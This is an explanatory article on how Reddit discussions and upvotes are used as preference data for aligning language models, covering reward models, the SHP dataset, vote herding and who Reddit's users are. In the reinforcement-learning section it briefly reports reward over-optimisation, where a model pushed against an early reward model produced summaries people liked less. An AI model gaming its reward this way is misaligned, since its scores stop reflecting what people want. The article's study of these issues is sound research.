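# Reddit discussions as training data for AI alignment: whom they represent and what their limits are

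## How does a Reddit discussion become training data for AI alignment?

Reddit is a discussion website, launched in 2005, where people post questions, stories and links, reply to one another, and vote each contribution up or down. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people want them to. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the goal as being helpful, honest and harmless. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from text that people have written and from judgements about which text is better. Reddit has large amounts of both, and for many years outsiders could download them freely, so researchers started using it early. The people who post, comment and vote on Reddit, and the researchers' choice of which of those contributions to use, determine whose idea of a good answer a model can learn.

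### How Reddit works

Every post belongs to a subreddit, a forum that users set up for one topic, with its own rules, in-jokes and habits of speech. Volunteer moderators run each subreddit and have wide discretion to make and enforce rules. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with the centralised moderation of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. A post has a title and either a link or some text. *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018) describes a discussion as a tree, with the post as the root and each comment attached to the post or comment it answers.

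Anyone can read Reddit, but only registered users can vote. The score of a post or comment is its upvotes minus its downvotes. A post's position on the page depends on its score and its age. In an example from the introductory guide *What Is Reddit?*, a 30-minute-old post with a score of 8 ranks above a 60-minute-old post with the same score. Comments with the highest scores appear first unless the reader chooses another order. Voting therefore both records an opinion and changes what later readers see.

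Reddit deliberately makes the displayed score slightly inaccurate to hinder spam bots, as Baumgartner and colleagues note. Researchers often call this score karma, but the karma on a user's profile is a running total that only approximates the votes received, according to the Reddit help page that Android Authority quotes.

In *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, Rijo (2026) puts Reddit's daily visitors at about 130 million for the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier, the trade publication PPC Land reported that the site had more than 23 billion posts and comments across over 100,000 active communities.

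Most researchers take Reddit discussions from the Pushshift archive rather than collecting them themselves. Jason Baumgartner and others outside Reddit have compiled the archive since 2015, and it reaches back to the site's beginning. The version that Baumgartner and colleagues described in 2020 held 651,778,198 posts and 5,601,331,385 comments from 2,888,885 subreddits. Each post or comment is a line in a monthly file, with fields for the text, the author's account name, the subreddit, the time of writing and the score. A comment also has an identifier for the post or comment it replies to, so researchers can rebuild the discussion tree and compare rival replies to the same post. Later editions cover 20,000 leading subreddits and then 40,000. *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) still used the archive three years after Reddit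 changed its terms of access.

The archive has some gaps in coverage, but its main limit is the information missing from its fields. The fields that Baumgartner and colleagues list don't include an author's age, sex or country, or who voted. Ten upvotes and no downvotes give a score of 10, as do ninety upvotes and eighty downvotes.

### How a language model learns a preference

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The OpenAI models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) processed 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. A pretrained model can continue almost any text in almost any manner, including badly. To narrow that range, developers fine-tune the model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions with good answers,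 which it learns to imitate. But according to Stiennon and colleagues, this training objective doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym, and the model also learns to reproduce the poor examples in the dataset.

Lambert observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In preference learning, developers therefore show a person two responses to the same prompt and record which one the person prefers. The two responses and the label recording that choice form a preference pair. Developers use many thousands of these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that people would probably choose.

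The usual link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has reward $r_A$ and response B has reward $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A 1.5 and B 0.5. From the difference of 1, the formula yields a probability of about 0.73 that a person would choose A. In training, the penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the response the person chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, in which case the training algorithm shifts the rewards to reduce it. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability.

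Suppose many people compare the same two responses and 73% of them choose A. The total penalty is smallest when the gap between the rewards is again about 1. Everyone could have a mild preference for A and pick it about three times in four, or 73% of people could always want A while the other 27% always want B. The two rewards would be the same in both cases, so you can't tell from them whether people were divided.

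The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that it earns higher scores. Developers have to hold this process back. When Stiennon and colleagues pushed it too far against an early reward model, people liked the resulting summaries less and less, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences. One brake is a penalty for straying from the fine-tuned model, which they wrote into the reward:

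$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $\pi$ is the probability of that response under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is its probability under the fine-tuned model from which training began, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. A model that maximised this quantity perfectly would multiply the original odds between two responses by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. With the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, and a reward gap of 1, the factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. A real training run does not get that far, but it moves the model in that direction, so a split of 73 to 27 among the people comparing responses can become near unanimity in the model.

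### What developers take from a thread

A Reddit thread can enter training at several points, most simply as text to imitate. Its posts and comments go into the pretraining text or a fine-tuning dataset, and the model learns to write like Reddit's users. Votes have no effect unless someone filtered the text by score.

Developers can also treat votes as preference labels. When two comments answer the same post, the pair goes into training as though somebody had compared them and picked the one with the higher score. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) was built this way. Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used data from Reddit, Stack Exchange and Wikipedia for a preference model's first round of training, before training it on human comparisons, which are more expensive to collect. On some subreddits, people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong, and researchers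 have used the community's verdict as a moral label for the story.

Researchers can instead take only the posts and pay people outside Reddit to judge what a model does with them. The best-known case started from the one- or two-sentence summaries that Reddit users often add to long posts, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). In 2017, Völske, Potthast and colleagues realised that these posts were a large supply of texts summarised by the people who wrote them. Their TL;DR dataset contains about 3 million posts.

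Stiennon and colleagues cut a collection of Reddit posts with user-written summaries to 123,169. They removed duplicates, kept only subreddits that a general reader could follow, filtered out topics such as graphic sex and suicide, and kept summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of the remaining posts concerned relationships. The researchers fine-tuned models to imitate the users' summaries, generated new ones, and sent pairs of summaries to workers hired through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms. The workers supplied 64,832 comparisons, which the researchers used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. People preferred the resulting summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate. Part of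 the advantage came from length, since the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries.

The prompts in this work came from Reddit, but the preferences came from workers, and upvotes were not used in the labels. In a sense the preferences were not entirely the workers' own, because Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement, trained the workers to agree with them and dismissed the weakest performers. On one subset of the comparisons, workers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%). Workers could still disagree after this training. On a post by a bride-to-be who dreaded shopping for a dress without her mother, four workers chose one summary and three chose the other. In a voluntary survey answered by 21 workers, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and nobody was 60 or older.

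This describes an earlier period, when a model that summarised forum posts was at the front of the field. By 2026, Lambert writes, professional workforces generate the preference data for the most popular models, and developers mix in judgements from other AI systems in proportions that outsiders do not know. Developers also prefer comparisons between responses from the model in training or a close relative of it, which old Reddit comments cannot supply. It is hard to establish how much Reddit data developers still use, because Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data and their collection methods.

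### Representative of whom?

A preference dataset represents a population, on a given kind of question, to the extent that its labels match the answers that population would give, so calling a dataset representative means little without naming the population. The workers who judged the TL;DR summaries represented the researchers fairly well, because the researchers had trained them to. Nobody designed the dataset to show whether the workers also represented Reddit's users or American adults.

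A skew in who votes can change the reward a model learns, as an invented example shows. Suppose a target population consists of two equal groups, and 80% of one and 30% of the other prefer response A. Then 55% of the whole population prefers A, and a reward model trained on everybody would learn a reward gap of about 0.2 between A and the alternative. Now let the first group cast 80% of the votes. The share for A rises to 70% and the gap to about 0.85, more than four times as large, though nobody's preference has changed. The skew distorts the labels only where the groups disagree, so evidence about who uses Reddit is not enough to show what a model learns from it.

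Visiting Reddit, writing on it and voting on it are also separate acts, and different kinds of people may do each. Many visitors arrive from a search engine, read a page and leave nothing that could become training data. People who write leave their words and an account name, while people who vote only contribute to a total. The number of visitors from search engines can change quickly. Rijo reports that search traffic was still falling in October 2026, and that Reddit warned that daily visitors might drop by a tenth or more by the end of the year. When Reddit presented its results for the last quarter of 2025, it told investors that the line between logged-in and logged-out users was blurring, so visitor counts may also become a poorer guide to who can vote.

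Which of these groups matters depends on how the data is used. A model that imitates comments learns from the writers, while a reward model trained on scores learns from the voters, who could choose only among the comments that the writers had posted. In the TL;DR work, the writers determined the topics and the paid workers supplied the judgements. A survey of Reddit's visitors is fairly indirect evidence of the preferences in a dataset of votes.

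Who the commenters are matters more when a model learns preferences from Reddit than when it learns grammar or facts. English speakers share most of their grammar despite differences of dialect. If most commenters got the date of a treaty wrong, a developer could look it up and correct the model without knowing anything about them. But a developer can't look up whether a blunt reply is better when one population hears blunt advice as kindness and another hears it as rudeness, so the answer depends on which population is chosen. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about harm, since people in different cultures disagree about what is harmful and how harmful it is. Stiennon and colleagues thought it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary. They wrote that for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave, researchers' own labels are probably the wrong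 standard, and people from the affected groups should help to define good behaviour and do the labelling.

Some preferences carry over from one setting to another. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, trained on summaries of Reddit posts that were mostly about relationships, agreed with workers about summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, almost as often as workers agreed with each other. But these workers came from the same hired pool as those who had judged the Reddit summaries, and the same researchers guided them, so the test doesn't show whether the preferences carry over to other judges.

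## How are upvotes turned into preference labels, and what do they measure?

Reddit never asks its users to compare two comments, so researchers infer the preference from the scores. But a score reflects how many people saw a comment as well as how much they liked it. If $n$ people read a comment, a share $u$ of them upvote it and a share $d$ downvote it, its score (with the extra 1 in SHP's definition) is

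$$S = 1 + n(u - d)$$

Suppose 1,000 people read comment A, and 5% upvote it and 1% downvote it. Its score is 41. Comment B has only 300 readers, but 12% upvote it and 2% downvote it, so its score is 31. A has the higher score even though B's readers liked B better. Researchers can download the score $S$, but the public data do not include the number of readers $n$ or the upvote and downvote rates $u$ and $d$.

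### The Stanford Human Preferences dataset

Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky at Stanford designed SHP with this problem in mind. It contains 385,563 preference pairs from 18 subreddits, mostly ones for asking questions, such as askbaking and legaladvice. The team chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where they expected posts to contain a question or an instruction and users to value replies for being helpful. They also wanted replies to have some objective basis rather than draw only on personal experience, so they considered askscience suitable but not AskAmericans.

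Reddit makes it difficult to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts of a subreddit, so the team started with the 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time and used Reddit's search function to find the 25 posts most similar to each. This gave them up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. They kept a post if it was text rather than a link, was written before 2023, had a score of at least 10, was not flagged as adult content and had never been edited. They dropped posts and comments by moderators and deleted accounts, and comments by the person who asked the question. Both comments in a pair had to reply directly to the post and have a score of at least 2. To stop a few very large threads from dominating, the team took at most 50 comments from each post, though 50 comments can still make 1,225 pairs.

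SHP includes a pair of comments only if the one with the higher score was also posted later. An earlier comment has more time to collect votes, so its higher score may only reflect a head start. If the later comment scored higher despite having less time, the SHP team reasoned, readers probably preferred it. ELI5, an earlier dataset of Reddit questions and answers, has scores but no posting times, so its users cannot apply this check.

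Suppose comment A appeared at 9:10 and comment B at 11:10. With the scores above, 41 and 31, SHP would discard the pair, because A's lead could come from its two extra hours. If B had reached 65 instead, the pair would go in with B labelled as preferred, a time difference of 7,200 seconds and a score ratio of about 1.6. Now add comment C, posted at noon, with a score of 12:

| Pair | Later comment | Higher score | Result |
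|---|---|---|---|
| A (9:10, score 41) and B (11:10, score 65) | B | B | Kept, with B preferred |
| A (9:10, score 41) and C (12:00, score 12) | C | A | Discarded |
| B (11:10, score 65) and C (12:00, score 12) | C | B | Discarded |

The dataset's documentation contains an error that could mislead anyone rebuilding it. The numbered list of filters reverses the timing condition, giving the preferred comment as the earlier one. The explanation at the top of the same page correctly gives it as the later one. The seconds_difference field matches that explanation, since it holds the number of seconds from the losing comment to the later, winning one and is never negative. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which trains a reward model on SHP, also gives the correct order.

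The timing rule keeps only pairs in which the later reply scored higher, so if the first reply to a question is excellent and everybody upvotes it, SHP includes none of its wins over later replies. The rule also accounts for how long replies have been up, but not for how many people read them. Once a later reply B has moved above an earlier reply A on the page, more people will probably read B than A, so B's position may explain part of its final lead.

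After the filtering, each pair has a single label, which is the same whether the winner led by 3 to 2 or by 300 to 2. Since Reddit deliberately makes the scores it displays imprecise, a lead of one point may not be real. The Stanford team suggest training only on pairs in which the winner has at least twice the loser's score, and on no more than five pairs from any post. On cooking questions where the test pairs had score ratios below 3.5, a model trained on this smaller set was more accurate than one trained on all the pairs. *VPO* (2024) keeps all the pairs but uses the vote counts to estimate the probability that people prefer one comment to the other, so that training can treat a near-tie differently from a large lead.

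Even exact vote counts would not be equivalent to asking readers to choose between two comments, because readers can upvote as many as they like. If sixty people upvoted both A and B but strongly preferred A, five more upvotes from people who saw only B would still cause B to be labelled as the preferred comment. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) classifies SHP as human-labelled data, which it describes as the gold standard for alignment, although SHP's labels are inferred from people's votes.

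A model can learn to predict these labels fairly well. The Stanford team fine-tuned FLAN-T5-XL, an open language model with 3 billion parameters, and it picked the higher-scoring comment in 72–73% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy on individual subreddits ranged from 65% to 80%. The team also released two preference models called SteamSHP, trained on SHP and Anthropic's helpfulness data. The larger reached 72.8% accuracy, and the smaller, with about a quarter of the parameters, reached 72.0%. The difference may be small because votes depend partly on things the text doesn't show, such as a comment's position on the page.

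The test pairs came from new posts in the same 18 subreddits. The team warn that a model trained on cooking preferences will do badly on questions about cars. The 72–73% therefore measures how well a model can predict Reddit's scores from the text of a post and its comments, in subreddits it was trained on. A model could achieve it whether the higher-scoring comments were more helpful or merely had a style that voters reward.

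Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* extends the method to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and holds between 1 million and 10 million pairs. The Reddit part covers 70 subreddits, up from 18. The Stack Exchange filters are looser and allow answers with negative scores. The reasoning is that moderation there is stricter and a negative score more often marks a wrong answer than an abusive one. The original SHP is still in use. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) takes its pairs from SHP's data for askacademia, askbaking, askengineers and askphilosophy.

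### Anthropic's earlier use of votes

Before SHP, Askell and colleagues built a larger set of pairs from Reddit votes for a preliminary training stage they called preference model pretraining. Millions of cheap pairs would train the model to predict roughly what people approve of, so that a few thousand human comparisons would be enough to refine it.

To make a Reddit pair, Askell and colleagues took a post from the Pushshift archive and sampled two sequences of comments that were identical except for the last comment. For instance, the two sequences might share a first reply to the post and end in different answers to that reply. They labelled the sequence whose final comment had more upvotes as the better one. This method can use exchanges deep inside a discussion, whereas SHP uses only direct replies to the post. They describe no timing rule, so a sequence could be labelled better because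 its final comment was posted earlier and had more time to collect upvotes. They removed deleted comments and bot comments, and restricted the data to 50 subreddits that they believed had the highest quality. This produced 1.1 million training pairs and 11,000 test pairs.

They also made 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange and 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism. Their main results come from a mixture of all three sources, with only about 13% from Reddit. Models with more than about a billion parameters did markedly better if they trained on this mixture before training on just 500 pairs from the final task. The benefit was smaller with 5,000 pairs. The final tasks included choosing the better summary, picking a sensible continuation of a short text and judging ethical scenarios. Reddit pairs alone also helped the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters.

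In these experiments, Askell and colleagues got better results when they split each pair into two separate judgements, that the winner was good and that the loser was bad, than when they trained on the ranking itself. The advantage, averaged over the later tasks, was about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and 2 with 5,000. They suspect that a model trained on one forum's ranking has to unlearn it when it is later trained on different preferences, while a crude sense of good and bad carries over more easily.

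They also found that models trained only to pick the winning Reddit comment had a small advantage when human data was very scarce. With more human data, they fell behind models that had skipped this extra stage. The gain lasted when the models also learned to write the winning comment. Imitation alone gave no gain, so the votes did add information. Askell and colleagues guess that a model trained only to predict winners picks up superficial cues, such as length or the frequency of certain words, and that having to write the comment forces it to learn more of the substance.

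In another experiment, they kept the higher-scoring comment and replaced the lower-scoring one with text from a language model. Training on these pairs transferred much better to continuing a text and somewhat better to summaries, perhaps because both tasks involve telling good text from machine-written text. Still, for these tasks, an upvoted comment was a useful example of good writing even without the lower-scoring comment for comparison.

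### Earlier votes influence later ones

Reddit shows readers the score while they are deciding how to vote, so one person's vote may depend on the votes before it. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social influence bias* (*Science*, 2013). Over five months, they gave false ratings to some of 101,281 comments on an unnamed news site that worked much like Reddit. They chose these comments at random, so any later difference between the groups had to come from the false ratings and not from the quality of the comments.

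According to MIT News, a comment with an artificially favourable rating was 32% more likely to get a positive vote from the next person who saw it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. False negative ratings attracted some extra negative votes, but other readers more than offset these with positive votes. The herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

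If one stray early upvote raised a Reddit comment's final score by 25%, a comment that would have scored 40 would score 50 instead. That would put it ahead of a comment with 45 but not one with 80. Herding of this size would therefore mostly affect the labels of pairs with close scores, which is another reason to prefer pairs with a large score ratio.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit and got a rather different result. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program picked new comments on posts that were gaining attention. It randomly upvoted some, downvoted others and left the rest alone, then recorded the scores four days later, excluding its own votes. Across 96,486 comments, a single downvote cut the final score by 37.4% on average. An upvote had no significant effect on the average, although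 some statistical tests detected a change in the spread of scores. In a separate experiment with 93,019 posts, an upvote raised the final score by 11% and a downvote lowered it by 5%.

Muchnik and colleagues found that false upvotes attracted more upvotes while other users corrected false downvotes, but on Reddit comments the false downvotes did the lasting harm. Glenski and Weninger attribute the difference to how the two sites displayed comments. The site in the earlier experiment ordered comments by recency, so a false vote changed a comment's visible score but not its position. Reddit ordered comments by their votes and showed only the first 200 by default. In a large discussion, one early downvote could push a comment out of sight, so nobody would correct the vote.

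A comment that sinks early is unlikely to reach the score of 2 required for inclusion in SHP, and the dataset can't show whether readers would have preferred it if they had seen it. SHP's creators acknowledge that their labels are not necessarily what they would have got by asking users to vote independently, and that models trained on SHP may not suit settings where people vote without seeing the current score. They leave open whether herding changes what people prefer or only how they vote at that moment.

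Scores still reflect quality to some extent. Medvedev and colleagues review two studies that tried to separate a post's quality from luck. One estimated quality from the way votes arrived over time and found that it correlated with the final score, though posts of similar quality sometimes got very different scores. The other followed images that people had posted to Reddit about eight times each on average. The same picture could fail at first and succeed later under a new title or in another subreddit. Strong pictures tended to do well eventually, but they had several chances, whereas a comment under a question is usually posted only once.

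### Who votes, and what they have read

He, Gordon and colleagues (2023), in *Cura*, studied the votes of Reddit users who had chosen to make their voting history public. Their sample contained 1,966,122 votes on 518,798 posts in subreddits about politics, jokes, science, gender and sexuality, and teenage life. The most active 10% of users cast 86% of the votes, about 55 times as many per person as the rest. Each user can vote only once on a post, so heavy voters have no extra weight on any single post, but they help determine the scores of far more posts.

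About 74% of the votes were upvotes. When upvotes are this common, almost any increase in readers raises a comment's score, which makes it harder to tell whether a comment is well liked or just widely seen. These figures are limited evidence about SHP because they concern posts rather than comments, and people who publish their votes may not vote like people who keep them private.

He and colleagues also tested how well the majority vote on a post predicted the votes of particular users. It was correct 65.9% of the time, compared with 82% for a model that knew how the user had voted in the past. Much of what looks like noise in a score is therefore stable disagreement between people, which a single label per pair does not record.

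Reddit users may also vote carelessly. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) recruited 309 Reddit users and recorded their clicks for a year with a browser extension. These users voted on 41,540 posts, and in 73% of cases they had seen the title in a list but opened neither the content nor the comments before voting. 31% of voters hardly ever opened either first, while 17% nearly always did. Users were also about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth.

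The 73% figure does not carry over to SHP's preference pairs, because SHP compares comments, and a reader normally has to open a discussion to find them and sees their text beside the voting arrows. The study's extension recorded many more votes on comments than on posts, but it could not show how much of a comment someone had read. The figure bears more directly on which questions SHP contains, because the SHP team began with each subreddit's highest-scoring posts and dropped any with a score below 10. However, the title of a post on a question-and-answer subreddit may contain the whole question, so someone who votes without opening the post may still have read it. The study's participants were volunteers, and Glenski and colleagues did not intend them to represent Reddit's users in general.

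### Reasons for an upvote

A reader can upvote a comment because it solved a problem, was funny or said what the reader already thought. SHP's labels are meant to reflect helpfulness, and the dataset uses subreddits chosen because that reading seemed reasonable there, but a comment's score doesn't show why people upvoted it.

Jokes are the best-documented case. Medvedev and colleagues describe a neural network that predicted the scores of Reddit comments from their text, timing and place in the discussion. Funny comments mostly scored higher than it predicted, and comments that set off a broad argument scored lower. This suggests that voters reward something in jokes that the other features of a comment don't account for, but it doesn't measure how much humour adds to a score, because the network may have been bad at recognising jokes.

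The sample entry in SHP's documentation shows how loosely two comments can be related. The post asks for a quick way to separate ten pounds of raspberries into individual seeds. One comment suggests an enzyme that breaks down cellulose. In the other, the commenter says raspberry stains fade and hopes a woman gets some nice photographs of the stains on her dress before they disappear. This second comment was presumably part of a running joke or a side conversation, but it still got enough votes to pass the filters. A model trained on this pair learns something about the tastes of people who read about cooking, but not much about how to choose between two serious answers.

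Upvotes for agreement are harder to detect because they can look the same as upvotes for a good argument. SHP has about 41,600 pairs from changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A high-scoring reply there may have the better reasoning or the more popular conclusion. On questions of fact, voters may favor a confident mistake. Someone who asks why a cake sank can try the advice, but most people who vote on a medical or legal answer can't check it and may go by whether it sounds right. SHP's creators warn that the preferred response is not necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no sources. They make an exception for askhistorians, where moderators enforce strict standards and expect citations, but it supplies fewer than 1% of the pairs.

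The reasons people upvote also vary between subreddits. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) used a language model to identify what highly upvoted content had in common in 80 popular subreddits, and found 64 distinct values in 2016 and 72 in 2022. The study then checked how many of these values were covered by existing automatic measures of prosocial behaviour, or behaviour that benefits others. Even when a measure had to detect only a quarter of the cases to count as covering a value, these measures covered just 14 of the 64 values from 2016 and 10 of the 72 from 2022. Upvoted content evidently has many virtues besides being kind or useful. Because a language model drew up the list, the exact numbers depend on how finely it divided the values.

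### How votes compare with other judgements

If votes measured a general human preference for better answers, a model trained on them should also predict what other people choose. Several developers have published results that can be used to check this.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language model of that name, reports testing the larger SteamSHP model. It agreed with 75.7% of the labels in SHP but with only 52.8% of Meta's own comparisons for helpfulness, barely better than chance. In the other direction, a reward model from the Open Assistant project agreed with 55.0% of SHP's labels. However, Meta's comparisons were difficult for every outside model. Open Assistant's model agreed with 53.8% of them, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, agreed with 58.6%. SHP also consists of single answers written by people, while Meta's annotators compared chatbot output. The low figure therefore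 can't be attributed to the votes alone, but it does show that success on SHP isn't evidence that a model can predict what chatbot users want.

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairer comparison. It trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 vote-derived pairs from each of Reddit, Quora and Stack Exchange, then tested the three resulting models on other people's judgements. One test used choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick between two chatbots' answers. The model trained on Reddit agreed with the visitors 55.1% of the time, against 60.2% for Quora and 62.8% for Stack Exchange. Stack Exchange came first on all five tests. Reddit beat Quora on two of them, including one that covers reasoning and safety, where it scored 77.0% to Quora's 69.0%.

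All three sets of labels came from votes, so the gap between Reddit and Stack Exchange shows that the forum matters as well as the method. Stack Exchange has stricter moderation, and the asker can mark an answer as accepted, which Wang and colleagues counted as an extra upvote. They describe no timing rule like SHP's, so Reddit's result might improve with better filtering. Subject matter seems a less likely explanation, because pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone did as well on the Chatbot Arena choices as pairs from the whole network.

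Wang and colleagues also tested the advice to prefer pairs with a clear winner. On Stack Exchange, pairs whose scores differed by only 1 or 2 points were about as useful as pairs that differed by 11 or more. Models trained on them agreed with Chatbot Arena's visitors 63.1% and 62.5% of the time, respectively. The Stanford team had found a benefit from larger score ratios, but only when predicting votes in the same subreddit. Pairs with a clear winner may be easier to predict without teaching a model more about other people's preferences.

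### The case for votes

Wang and colleagues argue for forum votes mainly because there are so many of them. After choosing Stack Exchange as the best source, they assembled about 15 million pairs, more than 200 times as many comparisons as Stiennon and colleagues collected from paid workers. With more data, their models steadily improved at spotting answers that were well written but wrong or irrelevant, and larger models improved on questions with a definite answer. More data brought no consistent gain on tests of subjective preference.

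Reddit users also vote without being asked to. They vote on questions that somebody really asked, for their own reasons and without being trained to agree with a researcher, whereas paid workers compare whatever a company shows them and follow its instructions on what counts as good. People who vote on a subreddit about baking or engineering are there because the subject interests them, and some know a great deal about it, while a paid worker may have no experience of it. The Stanford team add that a score pools many people's reactions, where a typical comparison records one annotator's choice, and that SHP's human-written answers complement datasets of machine-written ones.

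These are good reasons to expect votes to contain useful information, but they don't establish how much. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same chatbot separately on each of 14 preference datasets, using a method that learns directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model. After training on 500,000 pairs from SHP-2, the chatbot averaged 56.9 over a range of tests, compared with 56.8 before. Some individual scores changed more, with truthfulness rising from 56.6 to 62.2 and coding falling from 45.1 to 40.3. The gain in truthfulness is a little surprising because the labels don't track accuracy, and it can't be attributed to Reddit votes alone because SHP-2 also includes Stack Exchange. Training on HelpSteer, a set of 9,270 pairs for which people had rated several qualities of each response separately, raised the average to 58.0. The highest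 average, 61.0, came from training on 60,908 pairs with ratings by an AI model.

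## Who uses Reddit, and who writes what is scraped?

Researchers who want to know whose comments and votes they are using must survey people or guess from what they post. Most surveys cover people who visit the site, not those who write on it. The common picture of Reddit's users as young men goes back at least to 2016, when *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site*, by the polling organisation Pew Research Center, described the 4% of American adults who then used it. Its most detailed figures cover only users who got news on the site. Of these, 71% were men (compared with 49% of all American adults), 59% were between 18 and 29 (compared with 22%), and 47% called themselves liberal (compared with 24%), while only 13% called themselves conservative. Reddit's users in general also leaned young, male and liberal.

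### American visitors in 2026

The audience has since grown and changed. Between January and June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,511 American adults which social media they ever used, and 25% named Reddit. The rates in different groups were:

| Characteristic | Share of each group that uses Reddit |
|---|---|
| Gender | Men 27%, women 23% |
| Age | 18–29 40%, 30–49 35%, 50–64 18%, 65 and over 6% |
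| Education | College graduates 36%, some college 27%, high school or less 12% |
| Household income | $100,000 or more 36%, $70,000–$99,999 27%, $30,000–$69,999 20%, under $30,000 16% |
| Party (including those who lean towards it) | Democrats 32%, Republicans 20% |
| Race or ethnicity | Asian 43%, Black 26%, White 25%, Hispanic 19% |
| Place | Suburban 29%, urban 27%, rural 16% |

The 27% is the share of men who use Reddit, whereas the 71% from 2016 is the share of Reddit's news users who were men. To compare them, multiply each group's usage rate by the group's share of the population, then work out what fraction of the total each group supplies. If $p_m$ and $p_w$ are the shares of men and women among adults, and $q_m$ and $q_w$ are their usage rates,

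$$\text{share of users who are men} = \frac{p_m q_m}{p_m q_m + p_w q_w} = \frac{0.49 \times 27}{0.49 \times 27 + 0.51 \times 23} \approx 0.53$$

About 53% of the American adults who use Reddit are men. The survey's overall margin of error is 1.8 percentage points, and it must be larger for men or women alone, perhaps 2.5 points. Even if men's rate of use were that much higher and women's that much lower, men would still be only about 58% of users. The often repeated claim that two thirds of Reddit's users are men would be true only if men used the site at about twice the rate of women.

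The same method works for the other groups, but it requires assuming each group's share of the population. If people aged 18 to 29 are still about a fifth of adults, they are about a third of Reddit's adult users, compared with 59% of its news users in 2016. If college graduates are 35% of adults, they are half of the users. If the population has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, Democrats are about 62% of the users who favour either party. This figure isn't comparable to the 47% who called themselves liberal in 2016, because many Democrats don't call themselves liberal. The gap between men and women is now small compared with the gaps by age and education.

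Much of the change comes from growth. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025), the share of adults who use Reddit rose from 18% in 2021 to 26% in 2025. Pew is cautious about comparisons this far back because it stopped relying on telephone interviews in 2023. Still, the 4% of adults who used Reddit in 2016 can make up at most about a sixth of the 25% who used it ten years later. If 71% of those early users were men and all of them stayed, only about half of the people who have joined since can be men, because otherwise men would make up more than 53% of current users.

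Pew also counts anyone who "ever uses" Reddit as a user, whether they open one thread a month from a search engine or write there every day. The surveys cover only adults, so they leave out the teenagers who post on the site.

### Visitors from other countries

Most of Reddit's visitors are outside the United States. Reddit's *Q2 2026 Letter to Shareholders* (2026) reports a daily average of 53.2 million visitors in the United States and 77.1 million elsewhere. Those elsewhere made up 59% of the total, up from 54% a year earlier. In April 2018, most visitors were probably in the United States. The web-traffic company Alexa put the US share at 59% that month, as quoted in Thelwall and Stuart's *She's Reddit* (2018). Alexa and Reddit measured visitors differently, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

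Reddit told investors on its *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that machine translation, which it offered in 30 languages, was a major driver of new visits from outside the United States. It had also worked out which subjects interested people in India, and was doing the same in Australia, Brazil, Germany and France. Translation lets someone in Brazil read, in Portuguese, an argument that Americans had in English. That reader adds to the count of foreign visitors but doesn't change the training data unless they start to vote or write.

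The number of logged-in users, who can post, has grown more slowly than the readership. It rose by 7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while the number of logged-out users rose by 27%. Outsiders may soon be unable to track this difference, because Reddit (2026) told investors that it would stop reporting the two groups separately later in the year.

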